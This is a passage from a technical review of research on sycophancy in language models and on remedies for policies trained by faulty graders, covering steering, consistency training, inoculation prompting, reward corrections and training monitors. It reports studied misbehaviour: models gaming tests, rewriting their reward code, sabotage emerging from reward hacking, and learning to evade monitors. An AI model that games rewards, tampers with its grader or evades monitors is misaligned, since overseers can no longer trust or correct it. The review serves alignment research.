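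w = (average of h when the behaviour is present) − (average of h when it is absent)

A response's position along the direction w can serve as a detector of the behaviour. Researchers can also steer the model by replacing its list of activations, h, with h + αw, where a positive α should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. They compare two directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions are identical, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

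In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) applied this method to three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and flattering the user. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model could answer correctly on its own. In the early layers, the directions for false and true agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat in later layers. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both.

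Steering experiments suggested that the separation affects behaviour. In Qwen3-30B, steering toward false agreement changed the rate of false agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and the rates of the other two behaviours by at most about one point. The separation was less complete in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering praise changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9.

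This can be reconciled with the finding that suppressing sycophancy also suppresses useful updating, because the two studies measured different things. When a model in Vennemeyer and colleagues' test agreed with a true claim, it already knew the answer and had nothing to update. Shapira and colleagues tested corrections of answers that the model had got wrong. A model could distinguish agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones by recognising which claims match its own knowledge, and still use the same mechanism to accept any claim that contradicts that knowledge, whether true or false.

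Whether agreement on facts and agreement on opinions share an internal direction depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared cases where a model abandoned a correction with cases where it abandoned a neutral position on a matter of opinion. In Gemma-3-12B, the directions for the two behaviours had a cosine of 0.84, and either one could steer both behaviours. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine was −0.11, and each direction steered its own kind of sycophancy much better than the other. A result from one model may not hold for another that behaves the same way.

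Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced persona vectors in 2025, a coarser method that automates the subtraction of averages for a whole trait, such as sycophancy, and uses the resulting vector to monitor or steer the trait. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that a single vector can work even if sycophancy has several parts, because an average over mixed examples overlaps with each part's direction and so moves the parts together. Success with such a vector is therefore weak evidence that the trait has one mechanism.

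Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, tried to identify the components of sycophancy in a model's activations. They had a model rewrite neutral responses in steps, three times to be more sycophantic and three times to be less so. They then decomposed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into thousands of features and kept those that rose steadily with each step in either direction. These features had two main components, one for the intensity of sycophancy and another for rejecting the user's view, so rejection was more than an absence of sycophancy. But several of the features had automatic labels about role-play or submissive characters, so some may reflect a model acting sycophantic on request more than a model misjudging a claim.

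None of these three studies of directions included behaviour aimed at a grader. Anthropic's test on Claude Fable 5 suppressed a representation of a grader, which mostly changed superficial habits. Comparing that representation with a direction for deference to users would test for a shared disposition more directly than any of the sycophancy studies did.

### Beliefs in the prompt and beliefs in the weights

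Even a complete explanation of how models respond to claims in a prompt might not explain how they respond to a verifier whose verdicts were used to train them. The model reads a claim in the prompt while answering. If researchers delete the claim, the model usually returns to its original answer, and researchers can measure deference as the difference between the two answers.

A policy that has learned from its verifier to date the lighthouse's electric light to 1961 would give that year whether or not the prompt includes a claim about the date. Shapira and colleagues' measure would record no deference, because the policy's answer to the neutral prompt is already wrong. The verifier's influence may also be harder to isolate in activations. Researchers can find a direction for deference to users by comparing one model's activations on different prompts, but to study a verifier's influence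 they would naturally compare two models trained on different verdicts, whose activations may differ for many other reasons.

The mechanisms may differ too. The weights that Shapira and colleagues removed help a model act on what it reads. The question alone can trigger a learned habit of avoiding former states, even if the model doesn't read or recall anyone's opinion. The prompt results should apply better to a reward-seeking model that reasons about what its grader believes, or to an agent that receives the verifier's verdict as text and revises its answer.

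Researchers could test for a shared mechanism fairly directly with existing models, because Yue and Vance also worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They could repeat the pruning on the versions that had learned to refuse questions about former states. If deference to users fell while the refusals remained, the two would depend on different weights. If the models began naming the capitals again, and pruning random weights did not have the same effect, that would be the first internal evidence for a shared mechanism.

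## Trials of remedies for sycophancy on models trained by graders

Besides pruning weights, researchers have tried or proposed about a dozen remedies for sycophancy or for the damage done by faulty graders. Some change the model's training examples, prompts or activations, while others change the evaluator's reward. Most trials cover only one of the two problems, so there is little direct evidence that any remedy works on both. The trials involving graders also cover different behaviours, from an inherited blind spot to tampering with the reward, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

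### Training data that varies the user's opinion

In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023), Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google tried to train models to answer independently of the user's opinion. They turned labelled examples from public datasets into true or false claims, and put each claim in a prompt from an invented user who agreed or disagreed with it at random. The correct answer depended only on the label, so agreeing with the user didn't help a model during fine-tuning. The researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge correctly when the prompt contained no opinion. After fine-tuning, the models repeated users' opinions less often, even on questions unlike the training examples.

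Consistency training does without labels. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2025, in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*:

1. The model answers a question with no opinion in the prompt.
2. The researchers add a user's opinion to the same prompt.
3. They train the model to give its original answer to the new prompt.

Another version trains the model to have similar activations on the two prompts rather than to give the same answer. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally.

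These methods teach a model that the user's opinion is irrelevant, which is wrong when the user knows more than the model. The same problem appeared in the prompt experiments, where warning a model about agreeing with users also made it less responsive to reliable sources.

### Why a verifier's opinion can't be varied in the same way

Suppose a verifier's error has taught a policy that the lighthouse got its electric light in 1961. Consistency training would ask the question without a user's opinion and record 1961 as the answer to preserve. If the policy still answers 1961 when a user suggests 1954, the answers match and there is nothing to train. If it switches to 1954, the method would train it to go back to 1961. Consistency training could therefore preserve the verifier's error even when a user corrects it.

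Synthetic data has a related limitation. It shows a model that the correct answer stays the same when the user's opinion changes, but the verifier's judgment about the lighthouse is the same for every prompt, and no prompt mentions it. Developers could add an example with the correct date, but that would correct only one fact, and they would first have to know that the verifier was wrong about it.

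The nearest equivalent would be for developers to alternate between verifiers with different search engines and language models. An answer that one verifier mistakenly rewards would then often earn nothing from the next. This could help only with errors that the verifiers don't share.

A reward-seeking model is a partial exception, because it has beliefs about its grader that a prompt might influence. Researchers could state different grader preferences in the prompt and train the model to ignore them. But a model that recognises such prompts as tests might conclude that its real grader rewards ignoring stated preferences, and stay just as reward-seeking.

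### Adding a dissenter to the prompt

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted a remedy from research on human groups, where appointing a devil's advocate can reduce conformity. In their main experiments, a model answered a question after up to nine other participants had all given the same answer. For factual questions, the group's answer was wrong, and the researchers kept only questions the model had answered correctly on its own. Every model conformed to some extent, and did so more often on questions where it was less confident beforehand.

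The researchers then added a participant who gave a different wrong answer. This clearly reduced conformity in Llama 3 and Gemma 2. It had less effect on Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed less to begin with.

They also tried the method on sycophancy. A user suggested a wrong answer to a trivia question, and the prompt added a different wrong answer as dissent.

| Llama-3-8B version | Gave the user's wrong answer | With dissent | Answered correctly | With dissent |
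|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63.2% | 41.4% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Instruction-tuned | 25.2% | 12.4% | 74.8% | 87.6% |

Correct answers rose by about as much as sycophantic ones fell, so the models were not merely switching to the other wrong answer. A remedy designed for deference to a group also worked on deference to a single user, though in both cases the opinion was in the prompt.

The study's other remedy replaces a list of identical answers with one sentence saying that all previous participants chose that answer, because the model seemed to pay too much attention to the repetition. Zhu and colleagues did not try this on sycophancy, since a user's opinion usually isn't repeated, so there is little to condense.

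A devil's advocate has even less to argue against when a policy has learned from a verifier whose verdicts never appear in the prompt. It might help an agent that reads a verifier's report before revising its answer, because developers could add a dissenting report. Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

### Steering the model's activations

Bohacek and colleagues used the sycophancy features they had found in Llama 3.1 8B to steer the model. One of their methods, clamping, sets selected features to zero while the model writes. Another pushes the features toward the values they take when the model resists the user.

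They tested these methods on 50 prompts in which users described themselves and then asked a multiple-choice question. An LLM judge checked the responses for validating the user, being indirect, and accepting the user's framing, which were treated as signs of sycophancy. The score is the share of these three signs that the judge found, so lower is better.

| Method | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| Clamping, best of five settings | 0.33 |
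| Better of two system prompts | 0.33 |
| Persona vectors | 0.43 |
| Steering with features from simple contrasting pairs | 0.45–0.47 |

The comparison doesn't include an average for the unsteered model, so it can't show how much any method reduced sycophancy. The four other clamping settings scored 0.42 to 0.48, and the best setting's score may be partly luck, since it was the best of several tested on 50 prompts. Clamping's main advantages over a system prompt are that researchers can inspect the features it changes and that it doesn't lengthen the prompt.

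Bohacek and colleagues did not test whether steering against sycophancy changes behaviour aimed at a grader. Anthropic's experiment on Claude Fable 5 instead suppressed a representation of the grader.

Steering might do little to correct a blind spot inherited from the grader. If a model refuses to name the capital of Yugoslavia when the user has expressed no opinion, the features that track flattery may already be inactive, in which case setting them to zero would change nothing.

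### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts to produce the behaviour they want to avoid, then remove it after training. Suppose some training examples reward agreeing with a user who is wrong. If their prompts say "agree with the user even if he is mistaken", the model can learn to agree when instructed to, and is less likely to become agreeable in general.

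Unlike most remedies for sycophancy, inoculation prompting has also been tested on reward hacking. Wichers and colleagues applied it in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) to four kinds of unwanted behaviour, including code written to pass only the visible tests and sycophancy in maths conversations. For the code, the training prompts asked for programs that worked on the supplied tests and failed on other inputs. Across the four settings, the models learned less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the intended skills.

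This doesn't mean that sycophancy and reward hacking have the same cause, because inoculation also works on harmless habits. In another 2025 study with a similar title, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later wrote in English but still used capitals. The method may work on almost any trait that a prompt can request.

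MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a different benefit of inoculation in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks and then misbehaved in other ways, including sabotage. When the training prompts presented the cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. Inoculation therefore limited what else the model learned from cheating.

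The side effects of inoculation are less well understood. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy and cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and others in which it could still lead to undesirable generalisation.

None of these studies tested inoculation against a claim verifier's factual errors. An instruction such as "write whatever the fact-checker will accept" could be used without listing those errors. But Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation works better when the instruction already produces the unwanted behaviour before training. Before training, the model has no information about which facts the verifier will reject, so this instruction might produce very little of that behaviour. "Refuse questions about former states" would produce it, but developers who knew enough to write that instruction could correct the verifier's verdicts instead.

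### From sycophancy to tampering with the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) is the most direct test of whether a remedy for sycophancy changes behaviour toward a grader. Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on a series of increasingly serious ways to earn undeserved reward. The first was agreeing with users' political views, and later ones included altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. In a final environment that was not part of the training, the model had access to the code that calculated its reward. It sometimes rewrote the code, though in well under 1% of attempts.

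The researchers then retrained the model to stop exploiting the early environments. This reduced tampering with the reward in the final environment but did not eliminate it.

The result suggests that sycophancy and tampering had become connected in this model, since training against one also reduced the other. However, the curriculum had rewarded a series of exploits, which may have created the connection. The tampering also required access to the reward code, which a policy trained with a claim verifier normally doesn't have. Rewriting a reward is also different from adopting a grader's beliefs.

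Højmark and colleagues explain why this kind of retraining may leave reward-seeking in place. The usual way to correct a model that has learned the wrong goal is to add training situations where that goal and the intended one lead to different actions. This assumes that the wrong goal earns less reward there. A reward-seeking model infers which actions the grader rewards in each situation and earns full reward, so training does not push it toward the intended goal.

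If developers start penalising flattery, such a model may learn only that the current grader penalises it. The model could then pass every test for sycophancy but start flattering users again if it came to believe that the grader no longer penalised flattery. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against scheming generalised less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Measuring the grader gap before and after an anti-sycophancy treatment would show whether the treatment had changed the model's goal or only its beliefs about the grader.

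### A penalty on agreement

Other remedies leave the model alone and change what it earns. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia derive the smallest change to a reward that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. On prompts that convey a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any response that endorses it. In the notation of the amplification theorem,

λ = max(0, β · ln(m₁/m₀))

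As before, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing responses, and m₀ is the average over correcting responses. If m₁ is no greater than m₀, training wouldn't increase endorsement, so the penalty is zero.

In the earlier worked example, the true answer scored 0.2, the false one 0.8, and β was 0.2. If the user believes the false answer, the penalty λ is 0.2 × ln(exp(4)/exp(1)), or 0.6. Subtracting this from 0.8 gives both answers the same score. After training, the model then repeats the user's mistake 40% of the time, the same rate as before training, instead of the 93% it would reach without the penalty. The penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy the model already had.

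The policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinarily trained policy among all those that meet this limit, so the rest of the reward keeps as much of its effect as possible. Finding a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise, so the researchers also derive a single value for all prompts that convey false beliefs. This value keeps sycophancy from rising on average, but it can still rise on particular prompts.

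Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia call this part of their work theoretical. Its practical value depends on a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply their views without stating them, and a neutral response can be hard to distinguish from a mild endorsement. A policy trained against a detector may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

Some evidence supports a similar penalty. In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman measured agreement with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, and subtracted the result from the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia report that this reduced sycophancy in a test that sampled several responses and kept the one with the highest reward. The test did not train the policy further, so the policy could not adapt to the probe.

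Reading a model's activations may detect sycophancy more reliably than asking another model to judge the response. Bohacek and colleagues tested both methods at labeling responses as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting. On their main dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 60–64% of the time, while a simple classifier using features selected from Llama's activations was right 98.3% of the time. But the researchers had generated the responses by telling a model how sycophantic to be, which probably made them easier to classify than spontaneous ones.

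The formula would also work for a verifier's mistakes, with the penalised feature defined as "asserts what the verifier wrongly accepts", if developers knew where to apply the penalty. A sycophancy detector can compare the response with an opinion in the prompt, and developers can write prompts that contain known falsehoods. For a verifier, the measure of agreement is the verdict itself, so penalising every accepted claim would cancel the reward. Penalising only wrongly accepted claims would require knowing which verdicts are wrong, and it would still miss the refusals in the trivia runs, where the problem was that correct answers earned nothing.

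### Correcting for known error rates

It may be easier to know how often a verifier errs than to know which verdicts are wrong. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the error rates to adjust the reward. With ρ⁺ for the false-positive rate, ρ⁻ for the false-negative rate and J for 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻, their "backward" correction is

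corrected reward = (verdict − ρ⁺) / J

The verdict is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. For the maths checker described earlier, with a ρ⁺ of 33.6% and a ρ⁻ of 16.2%, an accepted answer receives a reward of about 1.32 and a rejected one about −0.67. On average, a correct answer then receives 1 and an incorrect one 0.

GRPO would undo this correction if developers replaced the old rewards with the new ones, because the correction only shifts and stretches the rewards. GRPO removes both changes when it subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after that step.

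Dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation. Their "forward" correction avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It gives accepted answers a weight of ρ⁻ and rejected ones a weight of ρ⁻ − 1. For the same checker, these weights are 0.162 and −0.838. The weights average zero for correct answers and −J for incorrect ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. In expectation, the update points in the same direction as it would if every verdict were correct.

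Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by having a small language model review a random sample of rejected answers. Suppose a checker accepts 100 answers and rejects 100, and the model reverses 5 of the 20 rejections it reviews, so about 25 of the 100 rejections are wrong. If all the accepted answers are right, the checker rejects about 25 of 125 correct answers, or 20%.

Both corrections improved training on maths problems, whether the verifier's errors were artificial or real, and the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent. But the formulas assume that the error rates don't vary with the question or the answer, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that bias remains when they do.

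This is a serious limitation when the verifier has a blind spot. In the earlier example, the verifier judges 95% of questions perfectly and reverses every verdict on the other 5%. If both overall error rates are 5%, J is 0.9, and the backward correction gives accepted answers a reward of about 1.06 and rejected ones about −0.06. On the reversed questions, the false answer's reward is then 1.11 higher than the true one's, instead of 1 higher, so the correction slightly strengthens the incentive to be wrong.

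Developers could estimate separate rates for each subject, but they would need to know which subjects to check. Yue and Vance suggest finding them before training by having the judge score answers that the untrained model gives consistently and counting the rejections for each kind of question. The model will probably stop answering the kinds of question that the judge mostly rejects. An adjusted rate still can't help with an individual fact if the verifier finds the same bad page and rejects the true answer every time.

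### Monitors during training

A monitor is a second evaluator that checks for a particular kind of misbehaviour while the policy trains. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) applied similar monitors to sycophancy, false biographies and cheating on programming tests. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and repeated each experiment ten times. Some monitors were LLM judges given a general description of reward hacking, and others were probes on the policy's activations.

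The sycophancy runs used medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it agreed with a physician's answer. To imitate a judge biased toward users, a wrong answer that agreed with the patient earned 0.5. Agreeing with the patient therefore guaranteed at least half the maximum reward, much as "I don't know" did in the trivia runs. The model learned to agree, although correct diagnoses would have earned more.

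For biographies, the reward combined the number of facts, the share that were true and a judge's assessment of quality. The model learned to add many facts and became less accurate, because the added detail raised the reward more than the errors lowered it.

The researchers first worked out better monitor designs on the programming tasks. In the other settings, they then lowered the threshold for flagging an answer, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. For probes, they removed flagged answers from training instead of penalising them.

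| Improved monitor | Sycophantic diagnoses | Biographies with excessive false detail |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | −23.2 points | −86.2 points |
| Probe | −22.4 points | −9 points |

The figures compare training with each monitor to training without one. In the medical setting, both monitors reduced sycophancy to about the level of a model trained without the reward for agreeing with patients. The probe lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it. The probe did poorly on biographies because it caught only about 30% of the bad ones that appeared during training.

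The same design reduced both sycophancy toward users and a failure caused by a factuality reward. But the biography model was padding its answers with false facts to earn the reward for detail, not adopting a verifier's errors about history. A monitor has much less to notice when a model omits a true fact because its verifier keeps rejecting it, and "I don't know" looks like an honest answer. To catch this, the monitor would need evidence that the model knew the answer, such as consistent answers from before training.

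Models can learn to evade a monitor used in training, so a monitor that was accurate before training may still fail. On the programming tasks, simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random did at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. This agrees with the theoretical argument that systematic errors do more harm than random ones.

Easier training questions reduced reward hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hard programming tasks ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. A policy that can often earn the reward honestly has less to gain from an exploit. The same reasoning fits Zhou's finding that a judge's approval can rise furthest above accuracy when the policy is usually wrong.

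### A jury of judges and the model's own vote

One possible remedy for a judge's blind spot is to add other judges. Yue and Vance tested a panel of five judges whose majority vote decided the reward, and set the panel to be as strict as the single judges. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers about former states. The models trained with it refused to give 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known.

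The jury failed because the judges tended to doubt the same answers, whereas the dissenter in Zhu and colleagues' prompts was guaranteed to disagree. For the same reason, a second language model used for appeals may confirm the first one's mistakes, making the estimated error rate too low.

Yue and Vance had more success with a grader that had no knowledge beyond the model's own. Before training, they sampled 32 answers from the model to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the grader rewarded only that answer. Otherwise, it rewarded only "I don't know." In the lighthouse example, a model that gave 1954 in 25 of 32 samples would keep earning a reward for that year, whatever year the guidebook gave.

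Averaged over six combinations of model and question set, this method scored 0.2 points below the answer key on a 100-point scale (uncertainty range 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The models it trained refused to answer questions about 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known, compared with 82% and 98% for models trained with the Qwen-based judge at its strictest setting. The method also required only 24,000 short answers before training, while a judge may have to score up to 30,720 answers in each run.

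The vote's reliability depends on how well the model's agreement with itself predicts accuracy. In five of the six combinations, an answer had to appear in between 8 and 23 of the 32 samples to be right half the time. In the sixth, Qwen on TriviaQA, it had to appear in 29, so the threshold of 20 rewarded many confident mistakes and the method scored 3.4 points below the answer key. Raising the threshold to 27 restored the score, but finding the right threshold requires a sample of questions with known answers.

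Better-informed graders still produced higher scores. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own votes, and models trained with a judge that saw the reference answers scored 3.1 points higher. Both graders also preserved the capitals. The vote can't correct a falsehood that the model repeats confidently, and Yue and Vance tested it only on short answers. Using it on longer answers would require some way to match claims across 32 different texts.

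Like consistency training, the vote uses answers that the model gave before outside pressure could change them. A vote might therefore reduce sycophancy if the researchers sampled answers to the question without the user's opinion. If the prompt included the opinion, most samples might repeat it, and the vote would then reward sycophancy. Yue and Vance's prompts contained no user opinions, so their experiment tested neither possibility.

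### Which combinations lack a test

The table also includes two comparisons relevant to remedies. "No test" means that the remedy studies described above report no result for that behaviour.

| Remedy | Sycophancy toward people | Behaviour learned from or aimed at a grader |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on the model** | | |
| Synthetic data with random user opinions | Reduced | No test |
| Consistency training | Reduced | No test |
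| Devil's advocate in the prompt | Reduced from 63.2% to 41.4% in a base model | No test |
| Steering against sycophancy features | Equal to the better system prompt; no unsteered average | No test |
| Suppressing a grader representation | No test | Mostly superficial habits changed |
| Inoculation prompting | Reduced in maths conversations | Reduced test-gaming in code; limited the wider effects of reward hacking; can have side effects |
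| Retraining on early exploits, including sycophancy | Directly trained against | Tampering with the reward reduced but not removed |
| **Acts on the evaluator** | | |
| Agreement penalty derived from theory | No training test | No test |
| Probe penalty on the reward | Reduced when selecting among samples | No test |
| Correction for known error rates | No test | Better maths training; bias remains if rates vary by question |
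| Improved monitors | Reduced by 22–23 points | False biographies reduced by 86 points (judge) or 9 (probe) |
| Five-judge jury | No test | Blind spot remained |
| Model's own vote | No test | Blind spot mostly avoided |
| Correcting the reward itself | Lower without the reward for agreeing with patients | Refusals of known capitals fell from 90% to 5% |

Of the remedies with results in both columns, correcting the reward itself is the only one with a result on an inherited blind spot. The right-hand column's results for inoculation, retraining and monitors are for some form of cheating, tampering or padding.

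A fairer comparison would use one model with both problems. Researchers could train Llama on trivia with a judge that rejects former-state capitals and gives partial credit for repeating a user's wrong answer. They could then apply each remedy to copies of that model, or to new training runs with the same judge, and measure how often the model still agrees with users and how often it still refuses to name capitals it knows.
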